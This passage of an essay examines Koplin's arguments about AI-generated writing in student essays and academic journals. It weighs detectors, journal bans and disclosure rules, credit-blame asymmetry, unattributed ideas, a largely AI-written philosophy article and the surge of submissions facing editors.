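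The 2025 papers, neither of which Koplin co-wrote, give two better reasons for caution. Flenady and Sparrow point out that a listener can challenge a human bullshitter to defend a claim and blame them if they fail, but nobody can hold a chatbot responsible in this way. Sparrow and Flenady add that people who use a computer that is usually right tend to stop checking it. If so, as chatbots become more reliable, their remaining mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed.

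### Ten stories about the same woman

The charge of bullshit mostly doesn't apply to fiction, because someone who asks for a story isn't asking for facts. With stories, Koplin and Hatherley worried about bias. Language models learn from their training text to associate men with strength and working as a mechanic, and women with beauty and working as a nurse. Koplin's slides cite a 2019 paper on the subject by Sheng and colleagues, *The woman worked as a babysitter*. The heroine of ChatGPT's ten stories, the "force to be reckoned with", was very different from this stereotype. Seven of the openings also mention her determination, and in five she is tall or stands tall.

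Koplin and Hatherley asked whether developers or users should be responsible for preventing biased output. Developers seem the better choice for this kind of bias, because it shows only when someone compares many stories. A user who asks for one story and gets a determined woman as a character can't tell that everyone else got the same character.

They also asked whether it is fair to hold AI to a higher standard than the rest of the media, whose habits it reflects. Their ten stories can't answer that question, because they all came from one prompt and one early version of ChatGPT, with no human-written stories for comparison. "The woman was a…" is an awkward opening that almost has to be followed by a striking noun, and people might choose the same few. A proper test would give the opening to many writers and several current models, then measure how similar the stories in each set are. If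 the human stories were just as alike, ChatGPT would only be repeating a cliché.

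## AI writing in student essays and in academic journals

In his slides, which date from about 2023, Koplin judges AI writing by what the writing is for. Teachers set essays so that students will think a topic through and show what they know, and a student who hands in a chatbot's essay has done neither. Researchers write journal articles to produce useful knowledge, and a sound new argument benefits readers whether a person or a program drafted the sentences. Koplin claims only that AI doesn't "inherently" interfere with research, since careless use can.

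A doctoral student writes a journal article both to contribute to knowledge and to learn how to do research, so Koplin's test gives two answers. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) argues that established scholars should also write their own prose. The post replies to Daniel Kodsi, editor of *The Philosophers' Magazine*, who had compared AI drafting to using a dictionary or conferring with an editor. Koplin could agree that writing helps scholars think, but he would still ask whether it gives readers better articles.

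### Five remedies for student cheating

In their 2022 post, Koplin and Hatherley thought ChatGPT's weaknesses gave teachers little protection. Its answers usually ran to 300–500 words, but a student could ask follow-up questions and add the replies. Its answers didn't take a side on whether abortion is permissible, but ChatGPT wrote a decent defence of abortion when they asked for one. They discussed five remedies, starting with software that detects AI text.

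ChatGPT's essays don't copy a published source, so ordinary plagiarism checkers may miss them. Most of the essays had an introduction, three body paragraphs and a conclusion, a pattern that a detector could learn. Koplin and Hatherley worried about students who happen to write that way. In his article for The Conversation, which interest.co.nz republished, Koplin reported that a detector OpenAI built and later withdrew caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If 20 students in a class of 100 submitted AI essays, the detector would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about seven other students.

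Newer detectors may do better, but students can also use AI to evade them. Savulescu and Schuklenk's *Forget Plagiarism* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT paraphrased its own text until Turnitin and several other detectors failed to recognise it. Routledge cites a University of Reading study in which researchers submitted AI coursework across a range of modules. Human markers also missed 94% of it, and gave it grades about half a classification above the average student's. The study comes close to the blind test that the 2022 post lacked.

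Routledge also cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% a year earlier. Some might only have asked a chatbot to explain a concept, so the figure doesn't measure cheating. In *Does AI mean more uni students are plagiarising their work?*, Curtis (2026) draws on 20 years of data from one university to suggest that plagiarism may be falling. AI could be part of the reason, since a student who would once have copied a classmate's essay can now generate a new one.

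Koplin and Hatherley's next two remedies relied on gaps in ChatGPT's knowledge. Teachers could assign a little-known author instead of Peter Singer, but students would miss texts that everyone in the field should know, and they could still ask ChatGPT about the author's position without naming the paper. Teachers could also ask students to apply a theory to current events, such as just war theory to the war in Ukraine, or to find and discuss a recent news story. In 2022, ChatGPT gave plausible answers to the news task, but the articles it discussed didn't exist. Neither remedy offers much protection now, because a student can give a chatbot the obscure paper, and a chatbot that searches the web can find a real news story.

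The fourth remedy was to let students use ChatGPT. It could handle some of the exposition and leave them more energy for analysis, but they might lose some writing skills. Teachers would have to give more weight to argument and less to prose, and fail anyone who submitted a single unedited response. Universities might also have to give all students access and training. Routledge favours teaching with AI and suggests using it as a tutor or debate partner. That may well help students learn, but the proposed marking scheme is outdated because current models can supply the reasoning as well as the wording.

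Koplin and Hatherley called the fifth remedy, supervised assessment with pen and paper, a "desperate measure". It is the only one of the five that still reliably keeps AI out. Routledge objects that exams can be narrow, encourage rote learning and make students anxious. They also leave no time for the reading and revision that go into a long essay. A reader of Routledge's article replied that a university is a gym for the mind, and that people still run races although driving is faster. The comparison is a good one, but an exam only tests what students can do unaided. It doesn't ensure that they have trained, and a student who has had AI write every practice essay may arrive unprepared.

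### The case against bans and disclosure rules

Koplin's slides compare four policies that journals had adopted by about 2023:

- Many journals had no restriction, often because they hadn't updated their guidelines.
- The JAMA Network and *Nature* journals required authors to disclose that they had used AI.
- *PLOS ONE* also required them to name the tools, explain how they used them and say how they had checked the results.
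- The *Science* family of journals prohibited AI-generated text.

Journals soon agreed that a chatbot can't be an author. A few papers had listed ChatGPT as one, but the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors concluded that it couldn't meet the criteria. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) describes a near-unanimous consensus against AI authorship, on the grounds that language models lack accountability. Journals still disagree about AI text published under a human's name. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to a manuscript's content, style or citations. The American Journal of Political Science's *Revised AJPS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy for Authors and Reviewers* (2026) instead emphasises transparency and accountability.

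The slides outline an argument that Koplin made in full in a 2023 article in the *International Journal of Applied Philosophy*. He prefers to ask what the rule against plagiarism achieves, rather than asking whether using ChatGPT resembles plagiarism and copying the rule if it does. He argues that publication norms should serve the goals of academia, the main one being useful knowledge. He credits this approach to James Stacey Taylor's work on publication ethics.

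By this standard, plagiarism has one merit, since it may revive a forgotten idea. But readers who don't know an idea's source can't look up other scholars' objections to it or the rest of the work it came from. Plagiarism also gives influence and prestige to the wrong person. Koplin noted on the slide that this "does not apply to LLM's", presumably because a chatbot's paragraph has no earlier author or critics to find. *Plagiarism, Theft, and Truth* (2026) likewise observes that plagiarism from AI may wrong no one, and proposes a model of academic integrity that doesn't depend on such moral comparisons.

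Koplin accepts using AI for routine writing, drafting, testing ideas and even producing whole arguments. He rejects adopting its output without examining it, which follows from his view that the output is bullshit. He also rejects using it to sprinkle a paper with citations or to summarise work the author hasn't read carefully.

Suppose one researcher asks a chatbot for an argument against paying kidney donors, then tests each premise, discards two, reads the relevant literature and rewrites the rest until she can defend it. Another researcher thinks of his own argument and writes every sentence, but cites ten papers he knows only from a chatbot's summaries. A ban on AI text would exclude her article and might well allow his, but Koplin would object to his article, not hers. If a summary gets a paper wrong, later authors may repeat the mistake, and researchers can spend years debating a view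 that nobody held.

Bans are also hard to enforce, because editors can't reliably tell who has broken them. *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), a post on the philosophy news blog Daily Nous, quotes a referee who was convinced within 20 minutes that a submission was mostly AI-written. The editor was less confident, so the referee had to write comments for an "author" who might not have written the paper. Even an enforceable ban would lose the benefits of careful AI use.

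Koplin's objection to disclosure rules is milder. He thinks journals should ideally not discourage uses that help research, and admitting AI use can put readers off. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* similarly argues that the harm to an author's reputation discourages disclosure where it matters most. In The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, a critic named Glynn takes a stricter view and calls a failure to disclose a lie. Glynn wants publishers to drop vague exemptions for "light editing". The charge of lying seems right for authors who break a rule they have agreed to, but it doesn't show that journals should have the rule.

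Disclosure rules have had little visible effect on AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. AI-assisted writing rose sharply even though 70% of the journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. This supports Koplin's doubts about policing, but it weakens his complaint that disclosure rules discourage useful work, since the rules may have mainly deterred authors from admitting that they used AI.

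The benefits are also less certain than Koplin suggested. He listed clearer communication among them, but Tech & Learning's *Academics Use AI To Write Papers Too, Says New Research* describes a study of 41,489 articles in 34 finance journals that found readability fell after ChatGPT's release, as words typical of AI became more common. Other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the decline, but the study doesn't support the idea that AI has made academic prose clearer.

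### Credit, blame and hidden debts

Koplin also co-wrote a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on what people deserve for work they do with AI. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu (2023), who also co-wrote it, explain the argument through Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house. The apprentice is to blame for the flood because he was at least negligent. If the spell had worked, he would have deserved less credit than if he had carried the water himself, because credit depends on effort, skill or sacrifice. The paper's term for this is "credit–blame asymmetry". Someone who uses a chatbot puts less effort into a good result and so earns less credit for it, but must still check for bad results.

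Early surveys in Britain, the United States, Singapore and China found that respondents blamed AI users about as much as people who worked unaided, but gave them much less credit. The difference in credit disappeared when the writer used a model personalised with information about them. Effort alone doesn't easily explain this, since a personalised model also saves work. Perhaps people give credit for text that still seems to be the writer's own.

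The asymmetry supports Koplin's view that authors should be fully responsible for errors. But it weakens another part of his case, because it gives a reason to require disclosure. If using AI reduces the credit an author deserves, readers who don't know about the AI will give the author too much.

*The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which Koplin co-wrote, describes a larger problem. In its hypothetical case, scholars use a chatbot to finish a half-formed argument, and the resulting paragraph closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by Smith that was in the model's training data. The scholars have never heard of Smith, so they don't cite her. Koplin and his colleagues compare this to cryptomnesia, in which people mistake an idea from a forgotten source for their own, except that these scholars never knew the source.

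Smith may still have lost credit she deserved, but it is hard to know whether her work influenced the model's output. The Bible appears so often in training data that its influence is easy to establish, and a well-known paper in a small field probably contributed to text that repeats its main ideas. But one obscure article might have made no difference, and the model could have produced the same idea by chance.

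The example also shows that AI text can cut an idea off from its critics just as plagiarism does, a harm that Koplin's slides had seemed to set aside. Suppose García found an error in Smith's paper in 1978 and Müller repaired the argument in 1981. Scholars who meet the idea only through a chatbot won't know to look for either response, and may repeat Smith's mistake. This objection is stronger than a complaint about credit because it rests on Koplin's own standard, useful knowledge.

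Disclosure solves only part of the problem. If the scholars say that ChatGPT drafted the paragraph, they no longer take credit for its idea, but Smith still gets none. Earp and colleagues add that publishing every prompt would be impractical and could make people less creative. They suggest searching the literature for earlier versions of an AI-generated idea, and say that journals could encourage or require a statement about AI use. Their position supports disclosure more than Koplin's slides did. Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026) describes a commentary that also makes researchers responsible for checking.

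*Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* (2025), a law review essay on Stanford Law School's site, also objects to rules that only require authors to disclose AI use, because they treat an author who used AI to correct typos the same as one who had it compose the thesis and most of the text. The essay recommends treating copyright infringement, plagiarism and bad scholarship as separate problems. *PLOS ONE*'s more detailed rule partly meets the objection, but it still gives an author no way to find out whose idea the chatbot has repeated.

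The journal *Ethics* treats as plagiarism some uses of AI that Koplin accepts. Under its policy, quoted in Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, authors commit plagiarism if they ask AI for a list of objections and present them as their own. Authors must also disclose which tools they used and how. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran at first took the policy to cover any pasted sentence, then concluded that it would allow AI to cut a rough 12-sentence paragraph to four. Many authors will probably guess at what the policy allows if a careful reader needs a discussion with other philosophers to work it out.

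### An AI-written article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

In 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's language model. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compared the process to the way a "heavy-handed supervisor" writes with a PhD student. The journal article names Goldstein as its only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgements.

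This is close to the use of AI that Koplin defended. A person chose the question, checked the work and took responsibility for it, and the journal thought the result worth publishing. But Goldstein and the journal's editor both described it as an experiment, so part of the article's appeal may have been how it was made.

Later that month the journal prohibited AI-authored content. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the new policy describes academic journals as having at least two functions, spreading new knowledge and identifying talented researchers. Researchers have many other ways to share knowledge, but universities have few other ways to find out who is good at research.

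Eva, Hadsell and Huitt had already argued in *Publishing Robots* against giving the second function so much weight. They imagine Bob, who wakes to find that he has written an excellent philosophy paper in his sleep. They think a journal should publish it, because journals exist mainly to circulate excellent work. If Bob's publications mislead a hiring committee, the committee should find a better test. They think journals should also publish excellent AI papers, provided a human sponsor checks and vouches for each one. They would limit sponsored papers, such as to one per philosopher each year.

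Bob the sleepwriter is a useful example because he is so unusual. One researcher like him wouldn't stop publications from being good evidence of talent, but thousands of researchers using Claude might. The credit–blame asymmetry supports the journal on this point, since an author who did less of the work has shown less ability. Savulescu and Schuklenk propose a compromise in which authors state in detail what they contributed. They accept that academic work has value both as knowledge and as human achievement, and think knowledge plausibly matters more. They admit that dishonest authors could lie, but a ban on AI text has the same weakness.

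Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) gives a further reason to care who wrote a paper, one that holds even if only knowledge matters. Nobody can check every argument, so readers use signs of quality to decide what deserves their time. A respected colleague's effort to find the right words is better evidence of quality than the same colleague's approval of a chatbot's draft. Koplin's test applies to the finished article, but readers have to choose what to read before they know how good it is. The argument's strength depends on how well human effort continues to predict quality, which could change as models improve.

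### More submissions than reviewers can read

Koplin thought his own remedy, better quality control, was more achievable than policing AI use. But it would be hard even if submissions held steady, and they have risen sharply. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) reports that editors in applied linguistics and writing studies have seen submissions double or even triple in a year, and that some authors return major revisions in a single evening. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, by a former associate editor of *Security Studies*, reports that submissions there also reached two or three times their usual level, and that many had little to do with the journal's subject. Editors rejected 75% of them without review.

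Koplin counted greater productivity among AI's benefits, but every extra manuscript takes time from the people he relied on to catch mistakes. A journal might therefore want to restrict AI text even if the best of it is excellent. Eva and colleagues' limit on submissions addresses this, but only for authors who admit to using AI. Limiting every author's submissions would avoid that problem.

Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, reaches much the same view as Koplin after 25 years as an editor of *Bioethics*. Although some authors now send the journal two or three full-length manuscripts a week, Schuklenk thinks editors should judge a paper's content and ignore how it was written. Each paper would need a guarantor, a named person who vouches for its claims and sources and faces professional consequences if they are false. The threat of such consequences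 would do little to deter the authors with false university affiliations whom Schuklenk describes in Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*, though editors can reject nonsense quickly.

Other institutions have started to penalise careless use of AI. The Conversation (2026) reported in May that arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, could ban people for a year for submitting papers with unchecked AI errors. This is close to what Koplin wanted, because it does not penalise people who use AI carefully.

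Software can catch some citation errors. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a commentary with false citations, which the Prindle Institute (2026) treats as a sign of wider failure in quality control. Schuklenk responded that the automated reference check at *Bioethics* would have stopped the manuscript before peer review. Such a check detects invented sources, whether a person or an AI invented them. But it would miss the mistakes of a researcher who cited real papers he hadn't read, because finding those would take a reviewer who had read the papers.
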